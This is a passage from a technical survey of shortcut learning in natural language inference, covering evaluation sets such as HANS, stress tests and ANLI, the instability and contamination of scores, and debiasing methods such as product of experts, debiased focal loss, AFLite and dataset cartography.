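Each rule is a special case of the one above it. Training on MNLI favours learning these rules. The lexical overlap rule gives the right answer on 2,158 training pairs and fails on 261. About half of those 261 have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care", so a model can learn a separate negation rule for them and still use the overlap rule elsewhere.

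HANS has 30 templates, ten for each heuristic, with 1,000 examples per template. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the templates. McCoy and colleagues used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because they often could not tell whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction. A three-label model's "neutral" and "contradiction" predictions both count as non-entailment, and chance accuracy is 50%.

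A BERT model that scored 84% on MNLI got 95%, 99% and 98% of the entailed examples in HANS right for the three heuristics, which give the correct answer in those cases. On the non-entailed examples, where the heuristics fail, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%. The average of the six figures is 54.7%, barely above the 50% that a system would get by always answering "entailment". A single HANS score can therefore hide the gap between the two kinds of example, and it can also rise simply because a model has become reluctant to predict entailment. Crowdworkers showed no such imbalance, scoring 75% on entailed examples and 77% on the others, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

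McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to MNLI, and BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. When they left entailed passive sentences out of the additions but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got none of the entailed passives right, which shows that it had learned something narrower than English syntax. They also tested BERT on an outside set of comparisons, in which one animal "is not more nasty than" another. The added examples raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

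### Stress tests and a combined suite

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read 100 errors made by a strong MNLI model of the time and built tests for the common causes.

- **Competence tests** require a specific ability. One replaces a word with its antonym ("I love the Cinderella story", "I hate the Cinderella story"), and another requires simple reasoning about quantities.
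- **Distraction tests** add a statement that is always true, which leaves the label unchanged because $p \wedge \text{true} = p$. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis reduces word overlap, and "and false is not true" introduces a negation. Repeating "and true is true" five times in the premise makes it much longer.
- **Noise tests** introduce spelling errors.

The model behind the error analysis fell from 74.2% on MNLI's matched development set to 47.2% on word overlap, 39.5% on negation and 15.1% on antonyms. The antonym labels are imperfect, since at least two of three annotators agreed that the pair was a contradiction for only 86% of a sample of 100 pairs. The word-overlap test adds words to the hypothesis that can bias a model away from entailment, while HANS can bias it towards entailment, so a good result on one does not imply a good result on the other.

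A low score on a stress test may only mean that the model has never seen sentences like those in the test, such as ones ending in "and true is true". *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning (2019)* describes checking this by continuing a model's training on a small number of stress-test examples. For word overlap and negation, this closed the gap between accuracy on the original test and on the stress test, which suggests that the original training data lacked such cases. It brought no significant improvement on spelling errors or length. For numerical reasoning, it closed the gap but reduced accuracy on the original test.

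The *HypoNLI* group later combined many of these tests in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), which sorts them by the kind of weakness they target and adds four transfer tests. The scores below are for models trained on MNLI.

| Category | Test | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues in the hypothesis | SNLI hard subset (fastText) | 72.2 | 80.0 |
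| | MNLI hard subset (word patterns) | 73.9 | 79.2 |
| Clues across both sentences | HANS | 63.8 | 80.0 |
| | Pairs on which single-word features mislead | 65.4 | 77.0 |
| Logical inference | Antonyms and other small word changes | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| | Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 88.6 |
| Stress tests | Overlap, negation, length and spelling | 63.5 | 73.4 |
| Transfer tests | RTE | 75.4 | 84.4 |
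| | SICK | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| | SciTail | 66.1 | 72.2 |
| | Expert-written diagnostic set (correlation × 100) | 36.2 | 50.5 |
| In-distribution | MNLI | 83.5 | 89.9 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because some tests have two labels and others three, but the stronger model gained 16 points on HANS and only 3 on SICK. Debiasing can improve scores on one kind of test while lowering them on the other. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT to discount word overlap, its HANS score rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, but its average on the transfer tests fell from 58.0 to 56.6, and it did slightly worse on both hard subsets. The drop in the average is small, and the average mixes accuracies with a correlation, but there is no sign that the gain on HANS carried over to the other tests.

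### Datasets from somewhere else

The simplest transfer test is to train on one existing dataset and test on another. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, did this with six models. BERT-base did best overall:

| Training data | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MNLI | Tested on SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
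| MNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measure each drop from the model's score on its own dataset. Because SNLI is an easier test than MNLI, this makes MNLI look like far better training data: a model trained on SNLI drops 14.9 points when tested on MNLI, while one trained on MNLI drops only 3.6 on SNLI. The order reverses when each model is compared with one trained for the target dataset. The SNLI model then scores 8.5 points lower on MNLI, and the MNLI model scores 10.0 points lower on SNLI.

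Cross-testing between SNLI and MNLI is also weak evidence about artefacts, because the two datasets share a protocol and some artefacts. SICK has a different origin, but part of the drop in performance on SICK may come from its narrower definition of contradiction.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, a harder test made of examples that people wrote to fool a model. A worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, and saw the model's predicted probabilities. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other workers checked the examples that fooled the model, and only confirmed ones could enter the test set. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process.

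| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and how-to texts |
| Model to fool | BERT-large | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models, with more training data |
| Confirmed model errors, share of examples | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa also trained on ANLI and a fact-checking dataset | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
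| The same, but seeing only the hypothesis | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

A score on ANLI below the 33% expected by chance is less alarming than it looks, because the workers selected examples that similar models had got wrong. This selection also makes ANLI unfair for ranking models. In round 3, XLNet, which nobody had tried to fool, beat RoBERTa with the same training data (48.3% against 44.4%).

The hypothesis-only results on ANLI are 10 to 16 points above chance, although Nie and colleagues describe them as poor, and in rounds 2 and 3 the full model is barely better. ANLI evidently has artefacts that a model can learn from its own training set. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scores between 29% and 33% on ANLI, so the artefacts in those two datasets do not help there. ANLI is therefore most informative about models that have not trained on it.

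### How the evaluation itself goes wrong

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times with different random seeds, which changed only the final layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap examples ranged from 5% to 55%, and accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%.

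Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, traced most of this instability to examples that resemble each other. If $c_i$ is 1 when a model gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise, the variance of accuracy over $N$ examples is

$$\text{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_i \text{Var}(c_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(c_i, c_j)\Big).$$

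A large HANS category gives much less information than its size suggests, because models tend to get examples from the same template right or wrong together. Suppose a test has 1,000 examples and a model gets each one right in half of its training runs. The standard deviation of accuracy is 1.6 points if the examples are independent, but 16 points if every pair has a correlation of just 0.1. After adjusting for test size, Zhou and colleagues found that HANS scores varied 7 to 18 times as much as MNLI scores for pre-trained models. Scores on SNLI's hard subset were about as stable as those on MNLI.

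Averaging over all of HANS hides some of the variation between runs, and Zhou and colleagues saw the overall score vary by about 4 points over ten runs. But the plain BERT-base baselines quoted above, 54.7% and 63.8%, differ by nine points, which is more than the seven-point gain from debiasing. Random seeds alone may not explain that difference, and training settings probably contributed. Whatever the cause, comparing a new method's HANS score with a baseline copied from another paper is not very informative.

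A test no longer measures out-of-distribution performance if researchers use its data to choose the model. Nie and colleagues tuned their models for each stress test on that test's own development set, so their high scores there do not show performance on unseen kinds of data. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning raised the scores of a BERT model trained on MNLI by 0.1 to 2.5 points on six other datasets. The effect could be much larger on a test where scores vary widely between runs. The best of ten runs typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 18 points above it on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap examples.

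Choosing a checkpoint by in-distribution accuracy is fair, but for some shortcut tests it is little better than choosing at random. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on SNLI and MNLI had correlations above 0.95 with each other during training, but low correlations with scores on most shortcut tests.

**Contamination.** Public test sets may be in a large language model's training data. *Shortcuts or Memorisation? (2026)* tests whether memorisation explains why models given corrupted text keep much more of their performance on MNLI, which is older and widely copied, than on ANLI. It finds little evidence that it does. Qwen3.8-27B could guess hidden words in ANLI nearly as often as in MNLI. A search of the pre-training data for OLMo, an open model, found the premises of 72% of ANLI's round 1 examples and 21% of MNLI's, but only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses in either, so the data contained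 many of the Wikipedia passages used as premises but few of the test pairs. *Lost in Inference (2024)* likewise reports almost no effect of contamination on Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. The question remains open for closed models, because outsiders cannot search their training data.

**Wrong or disputed labels.** As models improve, label errors account for a larger share of their remaining apparent mistakes. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models disagreed with the given label on the same 526 MNLI development examples, about 5% of the set, and some of those labels are doubtful. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS (2026)* found annotation errors in about 42% of the validation examples of FOLIO, a dataset for logical inference. Correcting the errors in FOLIO and a related test set raised leading models' accuracy by 11 to 23 points.

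Some disagreement between annotators is legitimate. *From Ground Truth to Measurement (2026)* analyses 500 MNLI pairs that four annotators labelled with written reasons and judged again two months later, which helps to separate slips from real differences in interpretation. *Lost in Inference* found that ANLI was still challenging for the largest model it tested, which has 405 billion parameters. It also found that models' label probabilities differed more from the distribution of human answers than the answers of two groups of people differed from each other. A test on which models are close to the maximum accuracy can therefore still be useful for measuring how well they reflect real ambiguity.

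### A minimal test plan

A reasonable minimum for judging a debiased version of SNLI or MNLI would be:

1. Train a baseline on the original data, with the same model, settings and number of examples, and report in-distribution accuracy for both.
2. Report the easy and hard subsets together, and HANS separately for entailed and non-entailed examples. Include at least one shortcut that the debiasing did not target.
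3. Use at least two transfer tests, one of them collected under a different protocol, and report each score as well as the average. ANLI is suitable if neither model has trained on it.
4. Run each model with at least five seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. On HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap examples, even a 10-point difference between two five-run averages could be luck, so that comparison needs 20 runs or more.
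5. Choose all settings and checkpoints on in-distribution development data before looking at the other tests.
6. Read a sample of the remaining errors for wrong labels and, for a large language model, check whether it has seen the test pairs.

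## Keeping the data and changing the training objective

Some methods keep the biased dataset and change the loss so that examples a shortcut can solve count for less in training. Most of these methods date from 2019 and 2020, when BERT was the standard NLI model. They usually rely on a bias-only model, a deliberately limited classifier that captures the shortcut. They differ mainly in whether someone must identify the shortcut beforehand and in how much they lower accuracy on the in-distribution test.

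### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train the bias-only model on the ordinary training set and then freeze it. Its inputs depend on the shortcut. For artefacts in the hypothesis it can be a hypothesis-only model. For HANS they used a linear classifier with five features, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. They then train the main model on the product of the two models' probabilities:

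$$p' = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b).$$

Here $p$ is the main model's probability distribution over the three labels, and $b$ is the bias-only model's. The softmax rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The loss is $-\log p'$ for the correct label, and training updates only the main model. Predictions at test time use $p$ alone.

The justification starts by splitting each example into its biased features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$. If the two are independent once the label $y$ is known, Bayes' rule gives

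$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(y \mid x^b)}{p(y)}.$$

When the labels are equally common, $p(y)$ is constant and can be dropped. The bias-only model already supplies $p(y \mid x^b)$, so the main model should learn $p(y \mid x^{-b})$, the prediction from everything except the shortcut.

A product of experts changes the gradient on the correct label's logit, the raw score that the main model gives that label before the softmax. In ordinary training the size of this gradient is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the main model's probability for the correct label. With a product of experts it is $1 - p'$, where $p'$ is the product's probability for that label. Suppose the main model is undecided and gives each label 1/3. Ordinary training pushes the correct logit up with a gradient of 0.67. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.9, the product also gives it 0.9, so the gradient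 shrinks to 0.10 and the main model learns little from the example. If the bias-only model is undecided too, the gradient stays at 0.67, and if it gives the correct label only 0.05, the gradient grows to 0.95.

Examples on which the shortcut fails keep influencing the main model even after it has learned them. Suppose the main model gives the correct label 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, while the bias-only model gives 0.9 to one of the wrong labels and 0.05 to each of the others. The normalized product of their predictions gives the correct label 0.49, so the gradient is 0.51, compared with 0.10 in ordinary training.

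In Clark and colleagues' experiments with BERT, this raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% and lowered it on MNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained both models at the same time and blocked the bias-only model's loss from changing any shared layers. Accuracy on HANS rose by a similar amount, from 61.9% to 66.3%, and MNLI accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. On SNLI, using a hypothesis-only model as the second expert raised accuracy on the hard subset from 80.5% to 82.2% and lowered it by 0.4 points on the full test set.

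Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, traced the lost accuracy mostly to examples that the bias-only model can solve. Suppose, for example, that the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 and the other two 0.35 each, so it is wrong by itself. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.9, multiplying the two models' probabilities and renormalizing gives it 0.89. The loss is then low, and training does little to correct the main model. When Utama and colleagues added the bias-only model back at test time, MNLI accuracy recovered, but HANS accuracy fell back to its old level.

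### Varying the weight of the bias

The independence assumption is often false. For example, another part of the pair may show that the shortcut is unreliable in that pair. Clark and colleagues built an artificial case by adding tokens to MNLI hypotheses. In 80% of pairs, the first token matched the label nine times out of ten and the last token was "0". In the rest, the first token was random and the last was "1". The bias-only model received only the first token. On pairs ending in "1", the main model trained with a product of experts gave the label suggested by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%. The main model had learned to cancel out the bias-only model's useless prediction, and it still made this correction after the bias-only model was removed.

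Their remedy, *learned-mixin*, lets the main model set the weight of the bias for each example:

$$p' = \text{softmax}(\log p + g(x)\log b), \qquad g(x) \geq 0.$$

The weight $g(x)$ comes from the main model's last hidden layer. In the artificial test, the weight was almost exactly 0 when the first token was random and about 1.9 otherwise. The suggested label's average probability rose to 34.5%, and accuracy with randomised tokens rose from 71.9% to 75.8%.

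However, the main model can also set $g(x)$ to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty on the entropy of $\text{softmax}(g(x)\log b)$, which is highest when the bias has no effect. They chose the strength of the penalty on the out-of-distribution test sets, so those results are optimistic. Even so, learned-mixin did worse on HANS than the plain product, scoring 64.0% without the penalty and 66.2% with it. In that experiment, it lowered in-distribution accuracy by at most 0.3 points. When Utama and colleagues used it against hypothesis artefacts, with the penalty strength fixed in advance, accuracy on MNLI's matched development set fell from 84.3% to 80.5%.

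*Debiased focal loss*, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, is simpler. It multiplies each example's ordinary loss by a weight that depends on $b_y$, the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct label:

$$-(1 - b_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y.$$

The higher $\gamma$ is, the less the biased examples count. The default is 2, and $\gamma = 1$ is the plain reweighting that Clark and colleagues used as a baseline. For an undecided main model, the gradients on the correct logit are:

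| Bias-only probability of the correct label | Ordinary loss | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss ($\gamma = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

An example that contradicts the shortcut thus counts about 90 times as much as one that fits it, compared with about 10 times under a product of experts. With BERT, this raised HANS accuracy from 61.9% to 69.3% while lowering MNLI accuracy by 0.6 points, and raised accuracy on SNLI's hard subset by 2.5 points while lowering it on the full test set by 1.0. Reweighting also beat the more elaborate ensembles on HANS in Clark and colleagues' experiments, with 69.2%. However, it needs some examples that the bias-only model gets wrong. In another artificial test, where the added token ruled out one label but did not identify the correct one, nearly all the weights were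 about the same and reweighting helped little.

With a weaker main model, overall accuracy fell much more. InferSent, a sentence encoder that predates BERT, gained 4.1 points on SNLI's hard subset with debiased focal loss but fell from 84.2% to 73.5% on the full test set. If easy examples make up about 67% of the test set, as in the original fastText split, accuracy on them fell from roughly 92% to 74%.

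Both approaches extend to several known shortcuts. A product of experts can cover an additional shortcut by multiplying in another bias-only model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did this with a hypothesis-only model and a model of the HANS heuristics. They gained 1.1 points on MNLI's hard subset and 6.2 on HANS, keeping most of the improvement they got from using each bias-only model separately. Liu and colleagues had more difficulty adapting Clark and colleagues' ensemble to several biases, and concluded that mitigating them together is not straightforward.

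### Softening the target

*Confidence regularisation*, the method Utama and colleagues proposed, keeps every example in play. They first train a "teacher" in the ordinary way, with the same architecture as the main model. The main model then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities $\hat p$ after a rescaling that depends on the bias-only model:

$$s_j = \frac{\hat p_j^{\,1 - b_y}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1 - b_y}}.$$

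The teacher's probabilities hardly change when $b_y$ is near 0 and become almost equal when it is near 1. For example, if the teacher gives the labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and $b_y$ is 0.9, the new targets are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The main model therefore learns to make less confident predictions on examples that the shortcut could have solved. The teacher's most probable label still has the highest target, because raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order. A product of experts does not guarantee this, which probably explains much of the difference in in-distribution accuracy.

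With a bias-only model of word overlap, the method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, about the same as the 69.2% from a product of experts in the same study. It also raised accuracy on MNLI's matched test set by 0.1 points, while the product of experts lowered it by 1.6. Against hypothesis artefacts, the method was safer but weaker, gaining 1.5 points on the hard subset of the matched test set, compared with 3.0 for the product of experts.

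Some of the gain on HANS does not come from the bias-only model, since learning from an unscaled teacher already raised accuracy to 64.4%. The full method also requires two rounds of training after the bias-only model, and it still needs the shortcut to be specified in advance. It works less well when the shortcut is enough to classify most of the data. On question pairs from the website Quora, where the task is to spot duplicates, word overlap alone was enough to classify almost 80% of the training examples correctly. This left too many targets close to uniform, and accuracy on true duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%.

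### Removing the information from the model

Adversarial removal works on a model's internal representation. In the version that Belinkov and colleagues applied to NLI in 2019, a second classifier tries to predict the label from the encoded hypothesis alone. Training improves this adversary as usual but reverses its gradient when it reaches the encoder, which therefore changes in whatever way makes the adversary's job harder. With $\lambda$ setting the strength, the encoder minimises

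$$L_{\text{NLI}} - \lambda L_{\text{adversary}}.$$

This method requires the researcher to know that the clue lies in the hypothesis, but not which words carry it. On SNLI, it lowered InferSent's accuracy from 84.2% to 83.6% on the full test and from 68.9% to 66.3% on the hard subset, where it should have helped. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues suggest that the encoder loses information it needs for inference. This probably includes information about negation, which Joshi and colleagues count as a necessary feature, because an encoder cannot interpret "nobody" if training has removed what distinguishes it from other words.

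*There Is Strength in Numbers* (Stacey et al., 2020) found that representations could remain biased after training against a single adversary, and that using several at once reduced the bias further. Larger representations were harder to debias and benefited from more adversaries.

Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, compared two ways of removing lexical bias. The first applies gradient reversal to the word embeddings. The second trains a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and projects the main model's representation onto the directions orthogonal to the bag-of-words model's representation. The final classifier then cannot use what the bag of words already expresses, while the embeddings stay intact. The projection reduced lexical bias more than gradient reversal did and kept overall accuracy competitive. It does not require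 a list of biased words, but it assumes that the bias is lexical. Zhou and Bansal applied it only to models that encode each sentence separately, because models like BERT compare the two sentences throughout and have no single vector that is as easy to regularise.

### When nobody has named the shortcut

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-built bias-only model with a small general-purpose one, assuming that a model with little capacity learns mostly shortcuts. They fine-tuned the 4-million-parameter TinyBERT on all of MNLI, froze it, and combined it with a 110-million-parameter BERT in a product of experts.

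The small model did find the known shortcuts. Among 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence, 46% were false predictions of contradiction, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis. Another 51% were false predictions of entailment, mostly with high word overlap. The method then gave these results, averaged over six runs:

| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MNLI hard subset |
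|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| Product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

Accuracy rises by 30 points on non-entailed examples but falls by 17 on entailed ones, so part of the gain comes from predicting entailment less often. The average over HANS rises by about 6 points. Adding the ordinary loss back recovers much of the in-distribution accuracy but loses about half of the gain on non-entailed examples.

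The method depends on the small model learning the biases but little real inference, because examples it solves by real inference lose influence along with the biased ones. When a 41-million-parameter model replaced the small one, BERT scored 97% on HANS's non-entailed examples but 3% on the entailed ones and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. The method may also amplify label errors, because it emphasises examples that the small model gets confidently wrong, and these overlap with a group in which mislabelled examples are common.

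Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use TinyBERT only to sort the training set. Examples that it labels correctly form the majority, and those it gets wrong form the minority. During training, their method (InterpoLL) mixes the representation $f(x_i)$ of each majority example with that of a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label:

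$$z_i = (1 - \lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\,f(x_j), \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 0.5).$$

For example, an entailed pair with high word overlap might receive part of the representation of an entailed pair with little overlap. The label stays correct because both examples share it, and the majority example always makes up at least half of the mixture. Training uses the ordinary loss and does not down-weight any example.

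The paper also reran older methods with BERT-base on MNLI, using five seeds each:

| Method | Needs a named shortcut | MNLI | HANS | Stress tests | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | No | 84.9 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 4 |
| Product of experts | Yes | 83.8 | 69.7 | 61.9 | 6 |
| Confidence regularisation | Yes | 84.7 | 71.9 | 62.5 | 7 |
| Product of experts with a weak learner | No | 83.8 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 6 |
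| InterpoLL | No | 84.6 | 75.6 | 66.5 | 5 |

The three older methods gained 7 to 10 points on HANS and nothing on the stress tests. InterpoLL improved results on both but lost 0.3 points on MNLI. It also raised accuracy on the MNLI part of GLUE-X, a collection of tests from other domains, from 68.7% to 71.5%, while the weak-learner method reached 68.9%. InterpoLL's gain on HANS was smaller for larger models, at 5.4 points for RoBERTa-large and 5.6 for T5-3B, the largest model tested.

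Korakakis and colleagues do not report these HANS scores separately for entailed and non-entailed examples, so some of the improvement could again come from the model predicting entailment less often. In their test of robustness to label noise, corrupting 5% of labels reduced MNLI accuracy from 84.9% to 41.8% under the ordinary loss and from 84.6% to 64.8% with InterpoLL. So little noise would not normally reduce accuracy that much, and something else in the set-up may be responsible.

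### One shortcut for another

Training a model not to use one shortcut does not necessarily teach it the task. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested three debiasing strategies and found that they can increase a model's reliance on other, hidden biases. Even debiasing against every shallow feature in a dataset did not always help a model with the task. This is a problem for any method that needs a list of shortcuts, because the list may omit the one the model uses instead.

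*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) describes a reverse word-overlap bias, in which models treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment, and reports that existing debiasing methods do not correct it. HANS cannot reveal this bias because every hypothesis in it reuses the premise's words. The study also found that debiased models' better generalisation did not come from minority examples, which casts some doubt on the usual explanation of why these methods work.

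The shortcut can also remain inside the model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used probing, which trains a separate classifier to read a feature from a model's internal representation. The bias was easier to extract from models that had become more robust on the tests. Korakakis and colleagues saw the same pattern for word overlap on MNLI. On their measure, where higher means easier to extract, the ordinary model scored 2.9, the product of experts 3.9 and confidence regularisation 4.5. InterpoLL scored 2.7. This need not be a fault, because a model may have to represent word overlap in order to use it correctly. Still, these objectives mostly change how the model uses the shortcut, and further training on biased data might bring the old behaviour back.

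### From SNLI to MNLI

The usual transfer test for these methods is to train on SNLI and test on MNLI. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, collected the published results, shown here as changes in percentage points from each method's own baseline:

| Method | Main model | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis-only adversary | LSTM | +1.38 | +1.67 |
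| Several adversaries | LSTM | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| Product of experts | BERT | −0.79 | −0.49 |
| Debiased focal loss | BERT | −0.82 | +0.02 |

The LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored only about 47% to 54% on MNLI even after debiasing, so its gains are weak evidence about stronger models. BERT's improvement on SNLI's hard subset did not carry over to the new domain, even though all four methods used settings tuned on out-of-distribution data. The drops are below one point and have no reported standard deviations, so it is safer to interpret them as no gain than as harm.

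Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected no gain on MNLI, because its artefacts closely resemble SNLI's and a debiased model makes less use of clues that still work there. On ten other datasets, their product of experts improved on the baseline by 0.2 points (SICK) to 3.8 points (SciTail). But they usually chose the strength of the debiasing on the target dataset's development set, so these gains are probably overestimates.

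Sanh and colleagues repeated the experiment with their weak learner and got less consistent results. The product of experts gained 4.4 points on SciTail and 4.6 on SPR, but lost 6.1 on the expert-written diagnostic set and 3.1 on SNLI's hard subset. Adding the ordinary training loss reduced the drop on the diagnostic set to 2.1 points and turned the drop on the hard subset into a gain of 0.8. No single strength of debiasing was best for every test, and someone without labelled examples from the target domain would not know which strength to choose.

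All of these methods also require control over the training process. As Stacey and colleagues point out, companies that offer fine-tuning of closed language models let customers supply examples but not change the training procedure, so for those models customers can change only the data.

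## Filtering or reweighting the examples already collected

Changing a dataset takes the least work when researchers reuse the examples it already has. They can remove the examples that reward a shortcut, or keep them all and give some less weight in training. Filtering out the examples that are easiest for models has raised accuracy on some out-of-distribution tests. Reweighting to balance individual words has worked less well.

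### Dropping what a simple classifier can predict

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes examples whose labels a simple classifier can predict. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which presents a dataset of commonsense fill-in-the-blank questions. An older method, adversarial filtering, had to retrain a large model in every round and needed a surplus of generated candidates to choose from. AFLite needs neither, because it computes the features of each example only once. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI. With the settings of their stricter version, the steps are:

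1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the training set, and do not use that 10% again.
2. Use this model to convert every remaining example into a fixed list of numbers, its features.
3. Split the remaining examples at random 64 times. Each time, train a linear classifier on the features of 50,000 examples and predict the labels of the rest.
4. Give each example $i$ a predictability score:

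$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i \text{ when held out}}{\text{all predictions for } i \text{ when held out}}.$$

5. Remove the 10,000 highest-scoring examples, as long as they score at least 0.75, and go back to step 3. Stop when fewer than 10,000 reach 0.75 or the dataset is down to a chosen size.

Repeating the filtering makes the remaining examples harder. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the examples left by a single round of filtering with one model, but only 62.6% on a set of the same size left by the full procedure.

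The filter works without anyone naming a shortcut in advance, but it does not distinguish a shortcut from an easy inference. For example, it removed the pair in which "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" entails "A man smiles", and kept the one in which people throwing tomatoes at each other entails a food fight.

For out-of-distribution tests, Le Bras and colleagues kept 182,000 examples, a third of SNLI, and compared them with a random third. These are RoBERTa-large's accuracies, averaged over five seeds:

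| Test | All of SNLI | Random third | AFLite third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, non-entailed: lexical overlap | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, non-entailed: subsequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, non-entailed: constituent | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Diagnostic set: world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress tests: competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress tests: noise | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

The gains on HANS are large, though the constituent score has a standard deviation of 15 points. On other tests, training on the filtered data made little difference compared with the full set, and it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the distraction tests. The paper gives no scores for HANS's entailed examples. The filtered set has many more neutral examples than contradictions. If filtering changed the share of entailments too, the model may just predict entailment less often, which would raise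 all three HANS scores even if its inference did not improve.

Filtering also helped when the models were then trained on ANLI. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 65.1% in round 1, but only from 48.3% to 49.1% in round 2 and from 50.1% to 52.8% in round 3. These results come from single runs, with no random subset for comparison.

The best-known result from this work is that RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6% under the stricter filter, which left 92,000 training examples. The researchers filtered the development set as well, so the fall reflects how much harder the remaining test is, not how a model trained on filtered data does on ordinary SNLI. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter had removed much of the giveaway wording. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that the filter had discarded many sound, easy examples and kept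 a larger share of disputed ones.

### Keeping the examples a model wavers on

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, select examples by how a model's predictions change during training. After each epoch (one pass through the data), they record the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to an example's correct label. Over $E$ epochs, the example's *confidence* is the mean of these probabilities and its *variability* is their standard deviation:

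$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \hat\mu)^2}.$$

Plotting one against the other gives a map with three regions. Three invented examples, each followed over six epochs, show where they lie:

| Region | Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.96, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
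| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.90, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.02, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Most of SNLI is easy to learn. Swayamdipta and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-large from scratch on the third of the data with the highest variability, and compared it with other thirds:

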